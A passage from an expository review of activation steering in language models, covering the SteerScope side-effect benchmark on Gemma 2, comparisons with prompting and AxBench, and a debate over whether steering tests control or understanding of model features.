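SteerScope, an October 2026 benchmark, therefore plots the target effect against side effects over a range of strengths. In Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, it compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The side effects include changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For each of these measures, the damage at strength α is

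$$\Delta M(\alpha) = M_{\text{unsteered}} - M_{\text{steered}}(\alpha),$$

where a higher M is better. SteerScope rescales eleven of these differences and averages them into one side-effect score.

Some recent methods beat prompting on the AxBench score. One of them, A-PSR, adjusts the steering strength for each token and raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a side-effect score of 0.12. But none of the methods that change activations produced a stronger target effect than prompting without causing more side effects. A user who needs a very strong effect might accept the extra side effects. The average side-effect score also weights every side effect equally, and the methods rank differently on different side effects.

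Side effects can also grow when the prompts change. On the 2B model, a simple steering vector raised the concept rating by 0.31 points both for English prompts and for prompts in four other languages. But it reduced how well the answers addressed the instruction by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 points in the other languages. A test in English that measured only the concept would not have shown this difference.

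For these language tests, Yang and colleagues had to go back to using one strength per method, which they chose by its average AxBench score on the English prompts. Because features need such different strengths, the results probably understate how well some methods could work with the strength tuned separately for each concept.

### Control and understanding

Bhalla and colleagues argue that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability. People often want to understand a model so that they can correct it, and an explanation that can't help them do so has limited value to them. Jørgensen and Hansen add that intervening can test a feature's label. A feature may appear to represent coffee only because of the texts researchers used to label it. If raising the feature makes the model write about coffee in unrelated contexts, the label is unlikely to be an accident of those texts.

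The opposing view is that steering tests control rather than understanding. Prompting had the best average on AxBench, but a successful prompt gives no information about the computation inside the model. ReFT-r1 did well because its developers trained it to steer, so its success doesn't show that the model itself represents the concept with the same direction. Steering also often pushes features beyond their usual values. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe it as a controlled form of damage, which they consider more useful in research than in a finished product.

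Both views are partly right, because a label can be read as different claims. The claim that a feature detects coffee needs to be tested on new texts, including some on related topics such as tea and cocoa. Raising the feature is a fair test of the claim that it promotes talk of coffee. To show that the feature caused a particular answer, the evaluator has to lower it in the run that produced that answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed the "Texas" features in a run that had produced "Austin". AxBench and the main experiments of Bhalla and colleagues test only whether raising a feature adds a concept to the output.

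Suppose a user asks for a quiet place to work, the model suggests a café, and an explanation names the "coffee" feature as the reason. The evaluator could set that feature to zero, leave everything else unchanged and measure how far the probability of the café answer falls. Doing the same to other, equally active features would show how large a fall to expect from any such change. If removing the "coffee" feature has no more effect than removing the others, the explanation is in doubt, though a second feature may carry the same information and make up for its loss.
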